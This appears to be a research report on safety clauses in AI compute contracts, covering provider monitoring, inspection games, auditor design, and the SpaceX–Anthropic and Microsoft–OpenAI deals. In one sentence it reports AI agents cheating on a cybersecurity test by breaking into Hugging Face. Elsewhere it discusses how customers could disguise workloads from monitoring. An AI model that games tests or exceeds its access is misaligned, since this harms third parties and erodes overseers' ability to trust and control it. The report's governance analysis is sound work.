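> *This clause is invented.* If an evaluator from Schedule 2 certifies that the Developer has paused training for safety reasons, the Developer may defer up to three months of minimum payments until the end of the term.

If the developer deferred paying $1.5 billion for two years, the provider would lose about $0.3 billion at an interest rate of 1% a month, and it could raise its price to cover that risk. Without the certificate, a developer with too few customers might claim it was pausing for safety when it actually lacked demand. Lenders that rely on the developer's payments may still object.

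### Restraining the provider

A developer has to trust the provider not to misuse a right to cut off compute, and a notice period is the simplest protection. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' written notice, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. SpaceX does not need a safety breach to give notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) notes that Anthropic's contracts with the three large cloud companies are much harder to end.

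Notice can also make an honest threat more credible. Suppose again that re-letting takes four months. A provider that gives three months' notice still collects its fees while it looks for a new tenant, so it loses only one month's margin, or $0.5 billion. If the 1% risk from the untested model is spread evenly over a year, a quarter of it falls within the notice period, so the provider avoids an expected loss of $0.75 billion instead of $1 billion. Cutting off the developer is therefore worthwhile with notice, though it wasn't without it.

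Three months' notice may be too short for the developer. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could lose the first part of its SpaceX capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May, before the replacement capacity arrives. A year's notice would give a developer more time, but in the example it would also leave the provider exposed to the whole risk. The parties could agree on long notice for ending the contract but let the provider stop a single dangerous model immediately.

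A cure period gives the developer time to fix a breach before the provider can act. This is sensible for late reports and weak passwords, but it can let the developer commit a serious breach without penalty. With 30 days to cure, the developer in the example could release its model untested, gain its lead over the rival and run the tests a few weeks later. The contract therefore needs to specify which breaches the developer can cure, and perhaps how often.

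An orderly hand-over limits the damage when supply ends. The developer needs time and network access to copy its models and data, and may need to keep serving customers until it has moved them elsewhere. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts* (2026), advises cloud customers to negotiate advance notice and help with migration. It also warns them about clauses that let providers reallocate capacity between customers during shortages. A provider with that right could take machines back without mentioning safety, so the notice and hand-over terms should also cover reallocation.

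Elon Musk has promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX takes its capacity back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. Whether SpaceX would keep this informal promise depends on how much it values its reputation with future tenants compared with getting the machines back sooner.

Developers could make providers' promises not to misuse safety clauses more believable by acting together. Medieval rulers similarly needed foreign merchants to trust their promises of safety. Notes on Greif, Milgrom and Weingast at adambrown.info describe the theory that rulers encouraged merchants to form guilds because a ruler's promise was more credible if the merchants were organised. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which supports this theory over some historians' view that the guilds were cartels. A league of developers might have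 the same effect if it refused to rent from any provider that misused a safety clause. But it could also boycott a provider that enforced a safety condition honestly.

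## Can a provider tell when a condition has been broken?

A provider can act only on a breach it knows about. It can measure its machines closely but usually can't see what the developer is doing with them, so some conditions are much easier to check than others.

### What a provider sees

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers about the information they collect. The table summarises what they found.

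| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | names, payment details, internet addresses | yes | often |
| Billing | type and number of chips, hours of use | yes | hardly |
| Cluster activity | power use, traffic between machines | yes | partly, by working less efficiently |
| Chip activity | how busy each chip and its memory are | in some cases | partly, by working less efficiently |
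| Content | code, training data, model settings | no | – |

The last row includes most of what matters for safety. Providers also don't normally see how a model behaves, because the prompts and answers are customer data.

Providers designed their services to limit what they can see of customers' data. Lu explains in *Compute Monitoring* (2025) that AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer encrypted storage and let customers keep the keys. All three also offer confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while the chips are processing it, so the provider's own staff can't read it. Their contracts also limit when staff may look at customer data. Lu found no public evidence that the leading providers examine the models their customers train.

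A developer that holds the encryption keys has much less need to check whether the provider is reading its model weights, but the provider then loses its most direct way to check on the developer's testing.

### Which conditions can a provider check?

| Condition | Evidence needed | Do ordinary records provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | chips, hours, type of work | partly |
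| Notify an authority before a large run | a receipt, plus usage records | mostly |
| Test each model before release | test results and their dates | no |
| Report serious incidents | knowledge of the incidents | no |
| Do no harm | what users did, and whether the model caused it | no |

A limit on training size is the easiest of these to check because the provider can use billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Suppose a contract forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for 30 days can do at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so the provider knows that the developer has not broken the limit on this cluster.

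This method is of little use for the largest customers. A developer with a million such chips could reach the limit in about 28 hours, so the total would almost always be high enough for a forbidden run. The same total could also come from many small training runs, or from serving the developer's own customers.

To tell one type of work from another, the provider has to look at patterns of activity. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with each other, but send little to the outside world. Researchers have trained software to recognise types of AI work from such signals with about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that this accuracy may not hold in real data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers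 trying to disguise their work.

Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 break the limit, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten of the breaches and about 50 permitted jobs, so only about one flag in six is correct. That is enough to justify questioning the developer but not suspending its service. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare in advance what they are running, so that the provider can investigate if the activity doesn't match.

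Usage records are much less helpful for checking conditions about testing. In a test for dangerous abilities, the model mostly answers questions, which looks much like serving customers. The provider can see that a new model has gone on sale, but it can't tell whether the developer tested it first, or how well.

A promise to do no harm is even harder to check. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A provider would have struggled to tell such an attack from the permitted test. It is more likely to learn of harm from the victim or the press, as Microsoft did before it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

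Each provider also sees only the work on its own machines. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, so none of them can calculate Anthropic's total compute use. A provider can check a limit on its own cluster, but checking a limit on the developer's total use requires the providers to pool their records or the developer to report to someone who can see all those records. Pooling would give competing companies information about a shared customer's plans, and the developer would probably object.

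### Better tools, now and later

Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection and software that classifies the work of cooperative customers are ready now. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and see how they are connected, but can't tell from the visit whether a developer tested its model.

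The tools that could reveal more are not ready. One is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Another is proof of training, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and a checker later repeats parts of the training run to see whether the results match. The checker needs the data and the model, so the developer has to trust the checker or the place where the check happens.

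Confidential computing could also eventually provide ideal evidence that a developer has met a testing condition. In principle, the hardware could certify that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, without revealing anything else. But Ansari reports that existing versions for AI chips don't work across many chips at once, which large models require.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. They think inspectors, cameras, measurements and, if necessary, a complete shutdown could keep a known facility within the rules. Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it gets harder as violations require less compute. Satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

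A provider knows where its own chips are, so the capacity a developer could hide from it under a compute contract is whatever the developer owns or rents elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal and commercial obstacles. These would be serious for a provider, since few customers would accept permanent inspectors and cameras if a competitor offered the same chips without them.

### Legal objections to monitoring

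Lu's main concern is a law that forces American providers to monitor their customers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by private companies acting for their own reasons. If a law made a provider search its customers' data, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to its searches.

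Legal protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials aren't protected, because the caller voluntarily gives them to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute use similarly and to give more protection to encrypted content. No court has settled how these rules apply to encrypted data in the cloud.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what the government can force companies to say. Lu thinks the government could probably require providers to report facts such as the length of a training run. An order to judge whether a model could be used maliciously would be more doubtful, because that judgment is partly a matter of opinion and the provider can't see the evidence. An order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

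A voluntary contract avoids many of these problems because the developer can agree to the checks. But American courts disagree about whether accepting a company's standard terms counts as consent to a search. In one case, the court found that a passing reference to law enforcement was not enough to show consent, but accepted a policy that clearly warned users. A safety condition should therefore specify which records the provider may examine and who may receive them.

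Lu recommends limiting mandatory reports to objective measures of use, which providers already have. She acknowledges that the measures easiest to collect may not be the ones most closely related to danger.

### How often should a provider inspect?

Suppose the provider has a right to inspect, and an inspection always reveals a breach in time to prevent the damage. The provider loses 1 for each inspection and 20 for each breach it misses. The developer gains 10 from a breach that goes unnoticed and loses 90 if the provider catches it. The loss of 90 assumes that the provider would carry out the penalty. The table shows the developer's payoff first and the provider's second.

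| | Provider inspects | Provider does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaks the condition | −90, −1 | 10, −20 |
| Developer keeps the condition | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game, a type of model they developed in the 1960s to study arms control. Each side has to be unpredictable. If the provider always inspected, the developer would never break the condition and the provider would be wasting its money, but the developer would always break the condition if there were no inspections.

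Let p be the chance of an inspection. The developer is indifferent between keeping and breaking the condition when

10 × (1 − p) = 90 × p

so p is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If the provider inspected less often, the developer would always break the condition, and if it inspected more often, the developer never would.

Let q be the chance that the developer breaks the condition. The provider loses an average of 20 × q if it doesn't inspect and 1 if it does, so the two losses are equal when q is 5%. In equilibrium, the provider inspects 10% of the time and the developer breaks the condition 5% of the time.

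In this model, a heavier penalty lets the provider inspect less often but doesn't change how often the developer breaks the condition. If the penalty rises from 90 to 190, the provider needs to inspect only 5% of the time to deter the developer. The developer still breaks the condition 5% of the time, because that rate depends only on what inspections and breaches cost the provider.

A provider that loses little from missed breaches tolerates more of them. If it loses only 2 from a missed breach, the developer breaks the condition half the time. If it loses less than 1, inspecting is never worthwhile and the developer always breaks the condition. This is a particular problem for safety conditions, because much of the harm from an untested model falls on outsiders. If a law made the provider pay for 18 of that harm, its loss from a missed breach would return to 20 and the breach rate to 5%.

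Cheaper inspections also lower the breach rate, which falls to 1% if each inspection costs 0.2. If inspections are less accurate and detect a breach only half the time, the breach rate rises to 10% and the provider has to inspect 20% of the time.

The provider can do much better if it commits to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it pays an outside firm to inspect at random 11% of the time, under a contract it can't cancel. The developer then expects a breach to lose it slightly more than it gains, so it keeps the condition. The inspections cost the provider an average of 0.11, compared with an average loss of 1 in the original game. A heavier penalty becomes useful, because the provider can then commit to fewer inspections.

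The model assumes that both sides know all the numbers and deal with each other only once. But a developer that hopes to renew its contract has more to lose from a breach than the stated penalty. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the model still gives a good reason not to rely on heavy penalties alone.

### Noticing a breach and proving it

Economists call a breach observable if the other side can notice it and verifiable if an outsider, such as a court or arbitrator, can confirm it. For example, a provider might observe that a developer released a model two days after training ended, too soon for careful testing. The developer could reply that it tested the model during training, and the provider could not disprove this.

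How the provider got its evidence also matters. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI forbids CoreWeave from accessing OpenAI's files. If CoreWeave read them and found that OpenAI had broken a condition, it would have to admit its own breach of contract to prove it.

A contract can make a breach easier to prove by requiring the developer to deliver a document. The provider then has to prove only that the document didn't arrive.

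> *This clause is invented.* Before releasing a model, the Developer shall give the Provider a certificate from an evaluator in Schedule 2, naming the model and listing the tests. Releasing a model without a certificate is a breach, even if the Developer tested the model.

A clause that requires a certificate signed by an evaluator is much easier to enforce than a promise to "test carefully". The provider doesn't need to see the model, so the clause also works with encryption. But the certificate is only as good as the evaluator who signs it, and an evaluator who wants more work from the developer has a reason to sign.

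### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A plant without an audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. Yet plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors made up the readings.

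The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were required to have this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
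- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported in 29% of audits that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, these false reports fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from using different auditors.

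Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. A second evaluator could repeat a test on the same model, but the two evaluators might disagree about whether the result was dangerous.

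Compute contracts could still copy much of the design. The two companies could agree on a list of evaluators, choose one at random for each model, and pay a fixed fee from a joint account. A second evaluator could repeat some of the tests. Having the provider rather than the developer choose the evaluator would only reverse the bias, since a provider that wants its cluster back might prefer a failing report.

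### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to have few rights. METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI models, did early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and the work should not count as an audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to private information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier evaluations.

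In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to its own employees', as announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR may publicly question these cuts without revealing their content.

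With this access, METR should be able to find out whether Anthropic tested a model before release, which a compute provider can't do. METR would find it harder to judge whether a model has harmed anyone, because much of the evidence would be in customer data it can't see.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest, which is for evaluators who study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If a compute contract relied on published reports, Anthropic could keep a bad result from the provider by withholding approval. Under the certificate clause above, withholding approval wouldn't help Anthropic, because it couldn't release the model without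 a certificate.

Under these arrangements, unlike the Gujarat reforms, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Anthropic is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove the fee as a source of bias. But a nonprofit may still hesitate to criticise the company if it wants to keep its access.

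OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the assessors are credible but that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

METR writes for the public, so a compute provider would normally learn of a breach when everyone else did. By then, the developer might have been selling the model for months. A compute contract could require the developer to let its evaluator tell the provider, before each release, whether the developer completed the agreed tests. The evaluator would answer only yes or no, so it wouldn't have to reveal any trade secrets.

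## What do real compute contracts say about safety, and have providers acted on them?

The clearest public claim that a compute provider can take back compute from a leading AI developer on safety grounds comes from Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk explained the deal in two posts on X, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time the week before with senior people at Anthropic to learn how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make sure their AI is good for humanity, and would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI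 engaged in actions "that harm humanity".

Musk described a check before signing and a condition that would last as long as the lease, but neither post gave a standard for judging a developer. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. The definition could be very broad, given that in February Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" and accused it of bias against several groups of people. Anthropic couldn't tell from the posts whether he would act over a cyberattack, a political answer or both.

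Euronews (2026) noted that the condition was not in the press release. It also reported that in early 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own AI company, generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors. Regulators on several continents opened investigations. One test Besanson proposed for telling a genuine safety restriction from a commercial one is whether the company holds itself to the same rule. The condition fails this test because, as Musk worded it, it covers only customers' AI.

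### The terms in the filings

SpaceX had to describe its large contracts to investors before selling shares to the public. Its first public prospectus, on 20 May, showed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Eight days later, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter" and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, added an initial period of three months before either side could give notice. In October, Anthropic's prospectus described a larger deal.

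| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Monthly fee | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX | $1.25 billion | 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk | not given | 180 days, then 90 days' notice |
| 3 June | SpaceX | $1.25 billion | three months, then 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Anthropic | about $3.1 billion at full delivery | January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice |

Musk's version probably agrees with the June filing, since three months and 90 days add up to about 180 days. But a literal reading of his post would give Anthropic at least nine months.

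The June filing says that Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data, and that the agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus 1 and a second data centre, Colossus II. Its description of the agreements mentions no right to reclaim capacity because of harm. It does mention taking capacity back for commercial reasons, saying that the arrangement allows "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives".

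By October the full monthly fee was about two and a half times the June figure, and Anthropic's maximum total payment had risen to $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated that payments would not reach that maximum until the second half of 2029. Either the two companies have extended the agreements beyond May 2029 or Anthropic doesn't expect to spend the full amount. The published accounts of Anthropic's terms don't mention a harm clause either.

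A summary can omit terms, so none of this proves that the contracts lack such a clause. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is public, so anyone can check its rules on suspension. SpaceX has not published its agreements with Anthropic, and its stated reason is the best evidence of how it saw the bargain.

### What SpaceX told the regulator

On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements. US rules let a company leave ordinary business contracts out of its filings, with exceptions that include any contract on which the business is "substantially dependent".

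SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that this exception did not apply. They wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage of compute, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They also argued that a company can't be substantially dependent on a contract that either side may end on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the exit clause therefore helped keep the contracts private.

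The claim about redeployment matters for any safety condition because, in the cut-off game, a provider's threat is believable only if the provider can re-let the machines quickly. If SpaceX's lawyers were right, SpaceX could afford to enforce almost any condition it had agreed with Anthropic.

Their claim had some support. SpaceX also rents compute to Google and has agreements with two smaller AI companies, Reflection AI and Cursor. It could also use the capacity itself to train its Grok models. But the lawyers had a reason to make Anthropic sound easy to replace, and Anthropic's payments were large relative to SpaceX's revenue. At the full June rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, of which its AI business brought in $0.8 billion.

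Anthropic has since become more important to SpaceX. SpaceX reported that an unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors finds the amount consistent with this, because it equals about $1.7 billion a month, which is between the fee SpaceX disclosed in June and the one Anthropic expects to pay from December. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of about $7.56 billion that quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. If all of the $5.0 billion went to that division, that customer provided about two-thirds of the division's revenue.

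From December, Anthropic's fee to SpaceX should be $3.1 billion a month. Business Today reports that Google pays SpaceX around $920 million a month, so SpaceX would need more than three new customers of Google's size to replace Anthropic. It might still find them if compute were severely scarce, though probably not all at once.

A break would also hurt Anthropic, since much of its short-term compute may come from SpaceX. The two companies therefore seem to depend on each other, though the exit terms make it unusually easy for either to leave.

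### Musk's promises and the repricing argument

Musk has said several times how he would or wouldn't use this position. In June he wrote that the lease might end or be renewed "at a lower price, the same price, a higher price", as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported.

In July, an X user claimed that Musk could cripple Anthropic by taking away its compute. Musk replied, "That's not my style," according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. He promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", and pointed out that his companies had launched competitors' satellites on fair terms and opened their patents and car chargers to rivals. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* adds that SpaceX had that same week released a new Grok model to compete with Anthropic's.

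This promise is informal, and it leaves Musk to decide what hurts "badly". It may also conflict with the right he claimed in May. If a model were harming humanity, SpaceX would presumably want to stop it at once, however much that damaged Anthropic's business. Musk didn't say whether the promise had an exception for that case.

The argument about price in November started outside the two companies, when Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, suggested on the *All-In* podcast that SpaceX could end the agreements on 90 days' notice and offer Anthropic new ones at two or three times the price. He said Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept, assuming that newly elected state governors slowed the building of data centres and made compute even scarcer. Musk replied that either company can leave, so SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither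 side should complain. This account comes from *马斯克回应 SpaceX 与 Anthropic 算力协议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Palihapitiya was describing hold-up, but his figures are hard to believe. Doubling the fee would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, or $18.6 billion a quarter, which is more than Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Anthropic has growing revenue and a lot of cash, so it might pay that much for a few months while it looked for other machines, but not for long. IT之家 notes that if the capacity Anthropic has ordered from Amazon, Google and Microsoft arrives early, Anthropic could be the one to demand new terms.

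Three days after the podcast, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts appeared on X, suggesting that the SpaceX agreements would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite, Infobae reports. On 18 November he told a conference that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. SpaceX had a total of only 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. Anthropic has announced no such order, and Musk has an interest in making demand for his data centres look strong.

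In these exchanges, Musk and the investors discussed whether SpaceX would need the machines, what they would be worth and how long Anthropic would stay, but not safety.

### What would a harm clause add to a free exit?

If the contracts do contain the safety right that Musk described, it would mainly let SpaceX leave sooner, because SpaceX can already leave without giving a reason.

How much time a right to act at once would save SpaceX depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose the two initial periods end on 31 January and 31 March 2027. If one of Anthropic's models caused serious harm on 1 December 2026, SpaceX could recover the first part of its capacity by ordinary notice around 1 May 2027, and the rest at the end of June. A right to act at once would save about five months on the first part and seven on the second. For harm occurring from April 2027 onward, it would save at most 90 days.

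If SpaceX used the harm clause to cut Anthropic off at once, it would forgo the $9.3 billion that Anthropic would pay, at full delivery, over a 90-day notice period, and it would lose the chance to look for new tenants during that time. Anthropic could also go to court over whether its model had harmed humanity, but it would have nothing to dispute if SpaceX gave ordinary notice. SpaceX would therefore do better to give notice unless it expected the harm to continue during those 90 days, for instance because a model was still attacking other companies' computers. Musk's promises to provide "a reasonable off-ramp" and not to hurt Anthropic badly also suggest that SpaceX would give notice. If SpaceX keeps them, it will probably give up speed, the main advantage of a harm clause.

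SpaceX doesn't need the clause as a pretext to satisfy the contract, but it might still want it to protect its reputation. A provider that evicts a tenant to charge the next one more will worry its other tenants. It may worry them less if it can say that the evicted tenant's AI was dangerous.

The clause is a weak way to influence Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic can't run a test that shows its models do not "harm humanity", and it could lose the capacity on 90 days' notice even if they did no such harm. A developer in that position has more reason to secure other suppliers than to change its safety practices.

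The same sentence would matter much more in Anthropic's contract with Google, which runs until July 2033 and is much harder to end. Google could use a vague harm clause to escape more than six years of obligations, or threaten to, so Anthropic would have good reason to insist on a precise definition and an outside judge. Carefully written safety conditions are therefore more likely in long, firm contracts than in short ones, although the public can't read most of either.

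### What the standard policies require

The acceptable use policies of the five providers below don't require a developer to test a new model before release or to stop training when a model reaches a specified level of danger. The table gives the rule in each policy that comes closest to addressing frontier AI safety. The entries for Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle describe the wording in use in 2025.

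| Provider | Closest rule |
|---|---|
| AWS | No breaking into other people's systems, and no promoting violence or "other serious harm" |
| Google Cloud | No illegal activity, and no deliberate spreading of viruses or other destructive software |
| Microsoft | No attempts at unauthorised access, and limits on uses where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone |
| Oracle | No use that causes damage or injury to people or property |
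| CoreWeave | Customers must report suspected violations of the policy |

CoreWeave's rule is the only one here that resembles a duty to report incidents, but it covers only breaches of CoreWeave's own list of forbidden uses. If a developer found during testing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would not have to report this, because nobody had yet used the machines for a forbidden purpose.

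Oracle's rule is the closest to the condition Musk described. It forbids harm whatever the cause, so it might cover an unforeseen accident. But it has the same weakness, because it doesn't say how directly the customer must cause the harm. In the hospital case, where a criminal uses a developer's model to break into a network, Oracle and the developer could both cite the rule's wording in their favor.

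Two of these providers do ask some customers to test. In a separate responsible AI policy introduced in 2023, AWS tells customers who use its AI services for important decisions, such as medical diagnosis, to assess the risks and put testing and human oversight in place. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services likewise tells customers to test their applications thoroughly and limit misuse. These rules mainly concern businesses that build products on AI models supplied through the cloud. They largely don't apply to a company that rents only chips to train its own model, so a clinic that adds a chatbot to its website may have to do more testing under its provider's rules than the company that trained the model.

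One reason is that the clinic's chatbot runs on a model the provider sells under its own name, so a scandal would damage the provider directly. Another is that the clinic is one of thousands of similar customers and has little power to object, whereas a frontier developer negotiates its own contract, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave. Tougher standard policies would therefore do little to bind the largest developers, who can negotiate exemptions.

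### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have made the most ambitious safety arrangement between a provider and a developer. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most powerful models before release. On paper, this is close to the testing condition in the earlier examples, because the provider helps decide whether a model is ready.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, according to *The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. Around the same time, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

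In the India test, Microsoft, the provider, skipped the review. It wanted to get the new model into its search engine, so it had the same commercial reason to hurry as a developer. A provider that sells its customer's models may not reliably enforce a testing condition, because it also loses sales with every month of delay. The story about the three changes shows how hard it can be to find out whether a review took place, even for people inside the company. Microsoft and OpenAI have not published any rule that would let Microsoft withhold compute if OpenAI ignored the board.

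A second term concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the original arrangement, Microsoft had rights only to OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI presented this as protection for its mission, since no investor would own such a powerful technology.

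The AGI clause put a condition on Microsoft, the provider, but its trigger was vague and OpenAI controlled it. OpenAI could in principle have ended some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by declaring that it had built AGI. This is the pretext problem with the roles reversed. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which OpenAI would pass once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is much easier to measure than general intelligence, but it has little to do with safety.

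The companies rewrote these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. According to their joint announcement:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power.

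The panel solves part of the problem by preventing OpenAI from triggering the clause by itself and Microsoft from disputing a declaration indefinitely. The companies accepted an outside judge once enough money was at stake, which suggests that they could do the same for a safety condition. But they did not name the panel's members or publish its test for AGI, and the announcement didn't explain the "guardrails".

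A provider can check a limit on computing power far more easily than it can check for harm. But this deal limits Microsoft's computing power, so OpenAI, the developer, would have to do the checking, on machines that Microsoft owns. The announcement described the limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they were unlikely to restrain Microsoft soon. They seem to protect OpenAI from a competitor more than they protect the public from an accident.

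BCLP's April 2026 analysis of the partnership covers technology rights, revenue sharing and cloud purchases, but not safety. BCLP is a commercial law firm summarizing the deal, so the omission is only weak evidence that the agreement has no safety terms. BCLP notes that the companies have repeatedly revised their agreement as OpenAI grew more valuable and became a competitor, so the October 2025 terms may change too.

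### AWS and Parler

Providers have cut off customers for causing harm, though the two best-known cases did not involve AI developers. The first involved Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Over several weeks around the end of 2020, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS said Parler had no effective process for dealing with such posts and suspended its account on 10 January, which took the network offline.

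Parler sued the next day. It argued that AWS should have given it 30 days to fix the problem, as the agreement required for some breaches, and that AWS had acted to help Twitter, a competitor that had recently signed a large contract with AWS. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the agreement also let AWS suspend or terminate immediately when a customer broke certain rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. She called the evidence that AWS had acted to help Twitter "dwindlingly slight".

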